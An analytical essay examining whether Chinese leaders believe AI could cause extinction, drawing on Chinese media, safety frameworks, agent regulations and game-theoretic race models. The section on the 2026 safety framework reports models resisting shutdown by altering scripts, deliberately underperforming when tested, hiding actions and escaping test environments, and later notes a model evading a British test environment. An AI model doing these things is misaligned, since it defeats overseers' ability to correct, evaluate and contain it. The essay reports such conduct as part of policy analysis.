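Zilan Qian's *China's Last Bus*, published in Asterisk, raises a more basic doubt about whether polls can measure enthusiasm for AI. More than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999, and Qian argues that the survivors and their children learned to treat each new technology as the last bus out, which they had to board whether or not they liked where it was going. People who think this way will tell a pollster that AI is beneficial, as enthusiasts will, and the usual questions can't distinguish the two groups. Qian cites one survey in which 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI while 49% expected it to replace jobs. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 79% of Chinese respondents said they did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway, the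 highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets Ipsos compared.

The public fear Qian describes is about work, and the government has responded to it. In January 2026 the state news agency said an action plan on AI and employment was coming. There is no sign of comparable public pressure over extinction, so leaders who feared it would have to act without much popular demand. They would also be telling people to slow down on AI after years of urging them to hurry.

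### The extinction debate in Chinese media

Chinese readers could easily follow the American warnings of September 2026. On September 10, the financial news service Cailianshe quoted Jacob Coxon as saying that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030, in *AI有可能“毁灭人类”？业内专家接连发出警告* (Huang, 2026). Guangming Online, the website of another Party newspaper, republished the Global Times account, according to Cowhig's translation. The gaming site 3DM also covered the story, but its article, *AI研究员：本十年末 AI可能会毁灭我们所有人* (2026), had "the end of this decade" in the headline and "the end of this century" in the text.

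Reassuring stories followed. On September 11 the portal Ifeng relayed an American experiment in which journalists asked four chatbots how AI might cause extinction. Its headline, *AI回答如何毁灭人类，杀手机器人被排在最后* (2026), emphasized that killer robots ranked last. Further down, the article mentioned that Google's Gemini rated loss of human control the most likely AI catastrophe. On September 23 Global Times ran *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (2026), whose headline says United Nations experts refuted AI doomsday talk. In the article itself, several members of a UN scientific panel only called such talk inadvisable. One of them was an executive at Google DeepMind and therefore not a disinterested judge.

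Some Chinese writers made their own arguments about extinction risk. Yu Huashen, an investment manager, wrote in a Sina Finance column in August that the risk was not exaggerated. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (Yu, 2026) proposes limits on very large deployments until developers have shown that their models are safe, tracking of advanced chips and huge data centres, and an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. These proposals go much further than the remedies in *Qiushi* in November. Yu also uses 智能爆炸 for an intelligence explosion in the technical sense, whereas *Qiushi* used 智能爆发, whose last character suggests an outburst more than a detonation. One columnist's usage is weak evidence for the looser reading of the *Qiushi* sentence.

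In *别只问AI会不会毁灭人类* (Guanchao, 2026), published on Ifeng, an essayist writing as Guanchao accepts that the Americans who fear their own work are sincere, which Global Times' experts would not. But Guanchao thinks everyone is wrong to picture AI as an enemy outside humanity. Guanchao worries about an existential risk other than extinction, in which a system defines the problem, selects the information and generates the options until the human in charge has nothing left to do but sign.

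The best-known sceptic is Fang Zhouzi (the pen name of Fang Shimin), a biochemist by training who became famous for exposing scientific fraud in China and now lives in the United States. In *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* (Fang, 2026), he writes that people who expect superintelligence to wipe out humanity have read too much science fiction, since today's AI isn't truly intelligent. He still thinks that loss of control could cause a major disaster and is becoming more likely. Companies want models that write their own successors, and once this needs no human input, he argues, AI could evolve as living things do. But the claim that AI isn't truly intelligent doesn't explain why such a disaster would stop short of extinction, since biological evolution has produced many lethal organisms that have no intelligence.

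Two days later, Fang wrote in *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑* (Fang, 2026) that a debate like the American one would not happen in China and would not be allowed. He was wrong about debate over whether AI might end humanity, because Yu's column and Guanchao's essay had already appeared on large Chinese websites. But he may be right about debate over whether Chinese developers are reckless. Yu's examples of worrying model behaviour all come from American companies, and even Zeng Yi's call in *People's Daily* to slow down did not accuse a Chinese developer of recklessness.

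### Opposite lessons from the same works

The fiction fits poorly with the claim that Chinese culture makes leaders indifferent to extinction. Both of Liu's stories are about people who will do almost anything to keep the species alive, and the state-run newspaper China Daily summarized the trilogy's moral in a headline, *Long-term view best option for humanity*. Enthusiasm for chatbots and delivery drones is not evidence of indifference to extinction.

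The claim about striking first has more support, because the dark forest is an argument for pre-emptive destruction. But the argument is not especially Chinese. *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival* notes that it resembles neorealism, a theory of international relations developed mainly by American scholars. Whitman Cobb (2021), writing in a US Air Force journal, recommends the novel as a source of insight into China's people and culture. Barack Obama also enjoyed the novel, but people don't generally treat that as evidence about American nuclear doctrine.

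Other readers see the trilogy as a warning. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that the war ends with both star systems destroyed, and suggests that Beijing and Washington learn from this. Quillette's *China, the West, and The Three-Body Problem* (2024) argues that the trilogy's themes undermine Liu's professions of loyalty to the Chinese state. If readers can't agree on whether the books support the government, the books are a poor guide to what it would do.

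Luo Ji also says that chains of suspicion stay short on Earth because people belong to one species, live close together and depend on the same environment, so they can talk before the suspicion deepens. On his reasoning, China and the United States are not hunters in a dark forest, but a superintelligent machine might be, because it would share little of this with us and could improve very fast. An official who took the novel seriously could therefore conclude that the two governments should fear the machine rather than each other, and cooperate against it. MOSS can also be read in two ways. Some viewers will see a reason never to give a computer such power, while others will notice that the engines that save the Earth need computers to run them.

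None of this should change an estimate of the leaders' beliefs by much. The trilogy was a bestseller long before Beijing had to make decisions about frontier AI, and it would be one whatever the Standing Committee now thinks, so its popularity is not evidence of the leaders' views. The surveys are slight evidence against level 3, because leaders at that level might have encouraged less enthusiasm. If optimism this high were 10% less likely under such leaders than under others, someone who had put the probability of level 3 at 20% should lower it to about 18%.

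State media coverage could become better evidence if it changed. In September, Chinese outlets carried the warnings and the rebuttals within two weeks of each other, which suggests that propaganda officials had ordered neither alarm nor silence. If the government were preparing the public for a slowdown or a confrontation with American developers, it would probably want state media to repeat the extinction warnings often, without the rebuttals.

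## What the state has done: rules, spending and the models it lets companies build

Rules and budgets are usually better evidence of a government's beliefs than speeches, because companies have to obey the rules and the money could have gone elsewhere. Since 2024, Chinese regulators have described in growing detail how people might lose control of AI. Meanwhile, the state has paid to spread AI through the economy and let companies train increasingly capable models and give many of them away.

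### Three versions of a safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework gives the fullest official account of loss of control. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the framework under the CAC's guidance and has issued a new version every September since 2024.

SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English version of the first framework, contains the sentence about AI that obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power. According to The Straits Times, the drafters also imagined such a system becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) reports that they suggested registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold. They gave no figure for the threshold, and companies could still build a system once they had registered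 it. But a capability threshold would be a natural starting point if regulators ever wanted to restrict which systems companies could build.

In the more alarming 2025 version of the scenario, AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The leap matters because gradual progress would give people time to notice a problem and correct it. The drafters also made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle and, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, introduced principles for grading risks. The Carnegie Endowment saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

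An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the new principle was meant to guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development. The commentary has less authority than the framework, but the regulator chose to publish it.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), itself uses similar words. It calls for prompt measures against risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security and "human survival and development" (人类生存发展), and for research into common guidelines on catastrophic AI risks. It came out on September 14, two months before the *Qiushi* essay, so the essay's reference to human survival was less of a departure from official language than it seemed. The essay still went further, because it described how the threat might arise.

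The third version also describes behaviour already seen in AI models. Some refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done, and some broke out of test environments into real systems. The drafters classify this behaviour as an inherent risk, but they put the broader danger of AI escaping human control among the secondary risks, as Zhang Hongshi did in *People's Daily*. Xi's phrase "inherent risks" may therefore cover the behaviour that could lead to loss of control, even if it does not cover loss of control itself.

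The drafters take a broad view of safety, however. They also count foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software among the inherent risks. They call promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk the starting point and aim of their work, so officials can quote them in support of either goal.

Foreigners were clearly one audience for the framework, and Thorbecke thinks its English edition shows that it was aimed at Western readers. But the Chinese text comes first, and officials launched the framework at a national cybersecurity event in Jinan.

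The framework is not mandatory, but regulators might use it as a benchmark, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the CAC's technical centres, admitted that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was among the things still missing.

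### Which rules companies must obey

The most important binding rules for large models are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC issued with other agencies in 2023. A company must register any public-facing model that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and pass a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company must show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values and avoids discrimination. The measures do not cover models that a company trains and keeps for internal use. If a Chinese company had built the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, the company would not have had to register it.

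A national standard from April 2025 gives companies detailed criteria for these assessments. It covers 31 categories of risk, including content, discrimination and reliability. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, translated the standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* and wrote in its introduction that it was unclear how far the authorities could enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition between Chinese developers and how quickly they update their models.

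Enforcement intensified in 2026, but China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this to requirements for labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models. The concerns that *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions are data leaks and hallucinations. Officials therefore mostly enforce what a government at level 1 would care about.

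The rules for AI agents come closer to addressing loss of control. Zhao notes in *China's new AI rules* that earlier regulations gave little guidance on agents. On May 8, 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers the first Chinese policy to treat agents separately. In the guidelines, the agencies name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and ask developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. They also say that users should keep final authority over an agent's decisions.

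City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that the guidelines provide for mandatory standards, registration and product recalls in sectors such as health care and public safety. They also set a goal of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027. Officials who thought agents might soon become uncontrollable would be unlikely to want them in most of the economy within two years. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the guidelines as "high-level opinions", so their effect will depend largely on the detailed rules that follow. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) reports that in July TC260 published guidelines advising companies to assess agents before using them.

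The National Emergency Response Plan now also covers AI, and Zhang and colleagues infer from this that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. But their threshold for a catastrophe is roughly dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, which is far from extinction. In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines that sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and tell companies how to prepare for, monitor, respond to and recover from them.

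Emergency plans work best for accidents that leave people able to respond. Zhang and colleagues prefer prevention, and they recommend that China require its leading developers to publish frontier safety policies, in which a company commits in advance to certain precautions if its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. California already requires something similar. China's Emergency Response Law lets governments suspend business activities that could make a disaster worse, so officials could probably stop a training run once an emergency had begun, but that would be too late if the system had already copied itself elsewhere.

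China does not seem close to passing a general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that regulators write separate rules for particular technologies, which lets them respond faster. The State Council planned in both 2023 and 2024 to send a draft AI law to the legislature, but its 2025 plan mentioned only legislation for the healthy development of AI. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation.

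Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court holds providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they are at fault, and that under the official commentary, developers are expected to take more care as their systems become more autonomous. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but little reason to prevent a disaster that nobody would survive.

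| Instrument | Does it bind companies? | Who checks | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes, if they serve the public in China | The CAC, before release | No, only a release |
| Safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | No | Mostly the companies themselves | No |
| Emergency plan and guidelines, 2025 | The plan directs officials, and the guidelines are advice | Companies first, then governments | Perhaps, once an emergency has begun |
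| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Mainly where regulators turn them into detailed rules | The CAC and sector regulators | No, though they provide for recalls |
| General AI law | Does not exist yet | Not decided | Unknown |

### What the state pays for

China's national plans are mainly about getting people and companies to use AI. The State Council issued its main document on "AI+" in August 2025. In a January 2026 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology described a "flywheel" in which innovation and wider use drive each other, and argued that safety had to be at its core for growth to last. That argument gives no reason to slow down.

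The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 extends "AI+". According to Yang Jianlei, who called AI a production tool in Red Flag Manuscript, the state wants to use the plan to build computing infrastructure somewhat ahead of demand, place data centres where there is enough energy, and connect them in a national computing network. Yang sees the country's huge electricity industry as one of China's main advantages.

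In January 2025 state-backed investors created a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. Two months later the NDRC announced a fund for AI and other advanced technologies, which it hoped would attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. Total state spending is hard to estimate because local governments and state banks also provide subsidies, cheap land and loans.

Spending on safety is even harder to measure, since state universities pay for much of the research and don't report it separately. But the national safety association had no visible budget in mid-2025, and there is no sign that the state spends nearly as much on preventing loss of control as on making AI more powerful.

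A shortage of chips restricts Chinese training runs more than any rule does. In a 2025 sample of the world's AI supercomputers by the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concludes that the limits are real but that Chinese companies are adapting to them. Beijing is trying hard to remove these limits, although it could leave them in place and blame Washington if it wanted to slow down. This is evidence that it does not want a slowdown, at least not one that applies only to China.

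### Open models and a narrow gap

Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. The government has encouraged companies to publish their models' weights, and Yang also wants an open-source ecosystem that China controls. Open release helps Chinese companies win users and gives China some economic leverage, so officials have reasons to support it that are unrelated to safety.

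TC260's drafters acknowledge that users of open models can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy. In the same paragraph they criticise closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit the rules companies build into them. According to Wen, the 2026 framework calls for better management of open-source safety. But neither the framework nor the other rules described here bar a company from publishing a model on the grounds that it is too capable. Leaders at level 3, who thought extinction plausible within years, would have strong reason to restrict open release early, because it is one of the few decisions they could never reverse.

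The best Chinese models are now close to the best American models available to the public, and Thorbecke suggests they may be only months behind. The gap with the strongest American models is probably larger, because American companies have unreleased models. Still, if a dangerous capability appeared in a public American model today, people might be able to download a Chinese model with the same capability within months.

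In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 evaded the limits of a British test environment, and there is no public sign that Chinese regulators restricted the model afterwards.

### What Chinese developers publish about safety

The seventeen companies that signed the alliance's commitments in December 2024 promised to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including for alignment. Zhang and colleagues report that a July 2025 revision added stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI in frontier fields, and that five more companies signed. The commitments are voluntary, and a company can keep them without publishing its findings.

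Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese safety policy in July 2025 as an example for developers to follow. It sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for more protection and oversight, while a "red line" marks an unacceptable risk and can lead to restrictions on further development or release. A company that adopted the policy might therefore have to stop work on a dangerous model, but no law requires companies to adopt it.

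The laboratory also tested recent models against these lines that month, and none crossed a red line. Some reasoning models did cross the yellow lines for self-replication or for deception and scheming. Models have improved greatly since then, and the August 2026 results from Concordia's own platform were more worrying.

Much less is known about what the companies find in their own tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results. A recent paper co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series in 2025 and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise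 could use them to produce complete attack code. This is a risk of misuse, and the results are little evidence of whether a model would escape control.

### Four explanations for warning and building at once

The first explanation is that China's leaders do not believe the warnings. If so, they would enforce rules on content, data and labelling, and cover loss of control only in non-binding documents. This fits the enforcement record and the safety association's lack of funding. It fits the frameworks less well, because each version has described loss of control more concretely, and under the agent guidelines, domestic developers should prepare for it. At least some belief at the top seems likely, because Xi himself has asked for measures against loss of control. Otherwise, the documents might show only that the regulators' experts believe the warnings and the leaders let them write.

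A second possibility is that the leaders think the risk is real but manageable. CNA describes policymakers this way. Such leaders would grade AI systems by risk, plan for emergencies, tighten the rules after accidents and keep spreading the technology. The 2026 framework and the agent guidelines follow almost exactly this pattern. But this does not easily explain why the state has been slow to build the tools it would need to govern AI. The CAC official acknowledges that regular testing is incomplete. The leaders may be more confident in their ability to control AI than their regulators' resources justify.

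This explanation also fits so many facts that it could become impossible to disprove. A ban on training models above a certain capability would count against it, because people who think a risk is governable rarely give up the technology. So would complete indifference after a serious accident at a Chinese company.

Under the third explanation, the leaders believe the warnings but race to build AI anyway because they are more afraid of a rival building it first. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), called AI a "core sovereignty capability" and said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The state's spending on chips and its officials' fear of falling behind also fit this explanation, but they fit the first two just as well, since a government that is not afraid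 of AI would want to win too.

Safety measures that barely slow development are a better test. Frightened leaders in a race could still pay for many more safety researchers, require tests of models that companies use internally, and demand strong security at the leading laboratories. They would hesitate to let the weights of their best models be published. There is little public evidence of any of this, so the second explanation seems more likely than the third. The difference in likelihood would be smaller if Beijing were doing much of this work in secret.

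The fourth explanation is that the leaders think the danger lies in stronger foreign models. In that case, they would strengthen China's defences against those models and worry less about domestic ones. Chen Yixin's passage on Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber fits this explanation well, as does Eric Xu's claim that Chinese developers may not yet be able to perceive the risks that Americans discuss. However, the frameworks cover all models, and Chinese models are only months behind, which makes it hard to believe that only American AI is dangerous. If this explanation were right, concern about domestic models should have risen quickly as the gap closed. Xi's stronger language in 2026 may be a sign of that, but it hasn't yet led to limits on what companies may build.

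Each of these explanations can be true of different people. The state security ministry worries about foreign cyberweapons, the regulator looks for ways to manage domestic products, and the economic planner wants faster adoption. The second explanation best fits the leadership as a whole. It corresponds to level 2, the belief that loss of control is possible some day.

### Costly signals that have not appeared

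Beijing could show a stronger belief through several acts that a government at level 2 would be unlikely to take:

- It could set a binding limit on the capabilities or computing power of new models, and apply it to Chinese companies even if foreign ones continued.
- It could stop a leading Chinese project because of what safety tests had found.
- It could forbid the release of a powerful model's weights on the ground that nobody would be able to recall them.
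- It could send inspectors to examine frontier models during training, before any company used them internally.

No public record shows that Beijing has done any of these things, and the lack of a suitable law does not explain why. In November 2020 regulators halted the share listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, and they could stop an AI project just as abruptly. They could also do it quietly by phoning the company, which would have strong reasons to keep the matter secret. The absence of a public halt is therefore weaker evidence that none has happened than it would be in a country where companies and newspapers could report one freely.

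The motive for such an act would matter too. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. The order limited those companies' computing power, but its likely purpose was to make them buy Chinese chips, so it isn't evidence that officials fear extinction. Their motive for halting a model would be similarly unclear if the model had also produced politically forbidden content or leaked state secrets. The most convincing evidence would be a decision to stop a model that had passed every ordinary test, made only because officials doubted that anyone could control it.

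## How belief in extinction risk would change a government's choices

No public record shows Beijing acting against a foreign AI developer out of fear of extinction, so we have to use theory to work out what such a fear might lead it to do. It might slow its own companies, race harder, or try to stop others. Simple models can show when each choice makes sense, but not what the seven men on the Standing Committee think.

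### A race between two governments

Suppose two governments each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. In this invented example, winning the race is worth 10 to a government, losing it is worth 2, and extinction is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 6.

Suppose one government expects the other to hold back. If racing alone carries a 20% risk of extinction, the first government has an 80% chance of getting 10, so racing is worth 8. That is more than the 6 it would get from joint restraint, so it races. At a 50% risk, racing is worth only 5, and holding back is the better choice. The two choices are worth the same at a 40% risk.

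The calculation changes if the other government is already racing. Two racers will probably cut more corners than one, so suppose the risk of extinction is 60% when both race. If humanity survives, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.4 × (10 + 2)/2 = 2.4. A government that holds back while the other races faces a lower risk of 50%, but it gets only the loser's 2 if humanity survives, so it expects 0.5 × 2 = 1 and would still do better to race.

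| One government's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 1 |
| Race | 5 | 2.4 |

At a 20% risk of extinction, the game is normally a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to hold back together. At 50% it is a stag hunt, in which each does better by doing what the other does, so joint restraint and a joint race are both stable. If one government were racing, the other would do better to hold back only if joining the race would push the risk above about 83%.

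*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, calculates how high the extinction risk must be for a government to do better by holding back when its rival also holds back. If the outcome where both hold back is worth zero, winning is worth a gain of W, and extinction is a loss of D, the risk must exceed W/(W + D). In the post's example, W is 4 and D is 6, so the threshold is 40%. It falls to 10% if extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if extinction is 99 times as bad.

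The values are open to dispute. One commenter on the post wrote that superintelligence might let leaders live far longer, so leaders could want to win more than their countries should.

### Why two frightened governments might still race

At a 50% risk, with the values in the table, holding back makes sense only if a government is more than 58% sure that the other side will hold back too. If the risk were 70% with one racer and 75% with two, being 23% sure would be enough. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw the encouraging conclusion from this pattern that the more dangerous the race is, the less reliable the checks on an agreement need to be.

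A government that also fears domination needs more assurance. Katzke and Futerman assume that states see being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case, along with extinction. Lowering the value of losing from 2 to 0 raises the confidence required in the first example from 58% to 67%.

A government can fear extinction and still lack this confidence. Suppose China's leaders put the risk at 50% but think the Americans put it at 20%. They would expect America to race whatever China did, so they would race too. The Americans might secretly agree with the Chinese estimate and still race, because they thought the Chinese were unafraid. Each government's expected payoff would then be 2.4, when it could have been 6. To avoid this, each has to believe that the other is afraid and knows the fear is mutual.

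Partial trust may not be enough either. If Beijing thought there was a 50% chance that Washington shared its fear, and an 80% chance that Washington would hold back if it did, Beijing could be only 40% sure of American restraint. Chinese reactions to Dario Amodei's September essay suggest that trust was low, and Americans who regard Chinese safety documents as mere diplomacy are no more trusting.

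Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find the same two games in a model for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Their paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that even governments whose interests favour cooperation need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments.

In another version of the model, AGI may arrive in any period, and until it does, both countries earn ordinary returns from their AI industries. As its arrival becomes more likely, those returns matter less relative to the prize and the danger. Believing that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder for a government that cares mostly about the prize and easier for one that cares mostly about the danger.

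Other models suggest that an agreement, once made, could last. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that winning is worth at most one and a half times as much as cooperating. On that assumption, a state would need about a 75% chance of winning for cheating to make sense. A state that valued domination more highly would cheat at a lower chance of winning.

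Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how much harder it is for a state to pause alone than to match a rival's pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that a state would match a rival's pause if catastrophe were at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It would pause while the rival raced only if catastrophe were at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures, whether a state pauses depends on whether it trusts its rival to pause too.

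### Cutting corners and the "suicide region"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a standard model of the idea that competition makes developers less careful. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of precautions. The teams also share a level of "enmity", from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where losing to a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. The values in the first example correspond to an enmity of 0.8.

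If two teams are at full enmity and capability varies over the same range as precautions, a disaster happens 50% of the time when nobody knows how capable any team is. With five teams, the figure is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk completely in this case, because a better chance of winning no longer justifies the extra danger.

If both teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises to 67% at full enmity and 42% at half, because the leading team will cut its precautions to stay ahead when it sees a rival close behind. This complicates arms control, since inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping an agreement may also learn how advanced its models are. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Their model also doesn't let the teams agree to stop, so it is better at describing how a race goes wrong than at showing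 whether governments have to enter one.

An article in the Lowy Institute's journal argues that Washington and Beijing both know AI is unsafe but race to build it anyway, because each fears the other getting it first more than it fears the danger. The article calls this the "suicide region". On this argument, a rational government ignores the risk because extinction would affect everyone, whereas only the winner would gain supremacy.

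Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts the argument into mathematics. Let π be the probability that the AI is safe, V its value, D the damage from a disaster and I the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything, the two sides expect:

- First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- The other side: −(1 − π)D

The damage appears in both lines, so it cancels when a government compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. If the chance of safety is 50%, the prize is 10, the cost is 1 and the damage is 100, deploying first is worth −46 and waiting is worth −50. The government would therefore deploy, even though it would expect to be much worse off than if nobody did.

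The damage cancels out only if the rival will deploy when this government does not, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would hold back, waiting is worth 0 instead of −50, and the damage affects the choice again. Tan is analysing only the right-hand column of the table above, where the other side is already racing. He accepts this, and contrasts his model with the RAND one, in which the countries can still choose. The result also depends on how much the winner takes. In his formulas, if the loser were sure of half the value, neither side would have a reason to rush.

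The Lowy article's claim about what both governments know is harder to defend. The evidence on China fits much better with a belief that loss of control is possible some day than with a belief that extinction is likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that, at least in public, China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Governments that underestimated the danger would also race, so a race would not show that either government knew about it.

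Tan's most important result for level 4 is that a government that thinks its own developers are safer than its rival's has more reason to hurry the more it fears extinction. For such a government, deploying first has a second benefit, because it replaces a more dangerous AI with a less dangerous one. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100 and the government thinks its own AI is ten percentage points more likely to be safe, the advantage of going first grows by 10. Chinese leaders who judged American developers reckless might therefore respond by speeding up Chinese ones.

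### A country that is behind

In the examples so far, the two sides are equal, but American companies have the strongest models and far more computing power. Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that Chinese leaders who expected a permanent American advantage would try to catch up or, if they could not, to stop AI development altogether. Delaney thinks in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to attack foreign AI projects, because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

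The first game supports this objection to treating leader and laggard alike. If China had a 20% chance of winning a joint race and the United States 80%, China's expected payoff from the race would be only 3.6 even with no extinction risk, less than the 6 from joint restraint. The United States' would be 8.4, so it would prefer joint restraint only if the extinction risk from a joint race were above about 29%.

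A country that is behind can therefore want a halt without fearing extinction, so a Chinese call for a halt would be weak evidence that China's leaders fear it. American officials would have reason to suspect that China was trying to erase the US lead, much as Global Times suspected Amodei of trying to preserve it.

A government that wants an agreement may still not hold back without one, and Roussel and colleagues find that the laggard may be harder to restrain than the leader. If the leader has about an 88% chance of winning when both sides are equally careful, their formulas imply that it would match a pause by the laggard however mild the catastrophe. The laggard would match a pause by the leader only if catastrophe were about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The leader would probably still win if both sides took precautions, whereas skipping them may be the laggard's best chance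 of overtaking.

These results differ because they define "restraint" differently. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win, so the leader usually wins after a joint pause and the laggard gains little. If a halt prevents anyone from building superintelligence, the laggard gives up a race it would probably have lost. Beijing might therefore prefer a complete ban to rules that slowed both countries equally.

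Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 330 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

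The evidence for the effect of falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis, and the effect is not statistically significant in some versions of that analysis. The players also risked only their own winnings and had no way to agree to stop. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a competitor that is behind acts without an agreement than of how it would respond to an offer to halt.

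### A rule for acting against a foreign project

A government that fears a foreign project can also try to stop it. A simple rule is to act if the reduction in extinction risk outweighs the direct losses from acting plus the added risk of war.

Treat extinction as a loss of 100, and let p be the government's estimate of the chance that the foreign project will cause it. Suppose that a measure works half the time, and that when it works it cuts the risk by a fifth. The expected gain is 100 × p × 0.5 × 0.2, or 10p. If the measure also adds a 5% chance of a war that would be a loss of 30, the expected loss from war is 1.5, so the measure is worth taking only if p is above 15%. A negotiation with the same expected gain and an expected loss of 0.1 is worth trying once p is above 1%.

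The table shows how the threshold changes with other assumptions. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Expected gain | Expected cost | Worth it if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 10p | 0.1 | 1% |
| Coercion with a 5% added chance of war | 10p | 1.5 | 15% |
| The same, with a 20% added chance of war | 10p | 6 | 60% |
| The 5% case, if failure raises extinction risk by a tenth | 5p | 1.5 | 30% |
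| The 5% case, if other developers restore three-quarters of the risk removed | 2.5p | 1.5 | 60% |
| The 5% case, if weakening a rival is worth 1 in itself | 10p + 1 | 1.5 | 5% |

A government at level 2 that estimated the risk at a few per cent would have good reason to negotiate but, on most of these assumptions, no good reason to use force.

The government should compare coercion with negotiation as well as with doing nothing. If both had the same expected benefit, negotiation would be better however much the government feared extinction, because it does less harm. Coercion becomes more attractive when talks are unlikely to succeed. If negotiation worked only one time in ten instead of half the time, coercion would be the better choice once p was above 17.5%. A frightened government might still try talks first if it thought there was time, because a failed negotiation does little harm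 and a failed attack could make later talks impossible.

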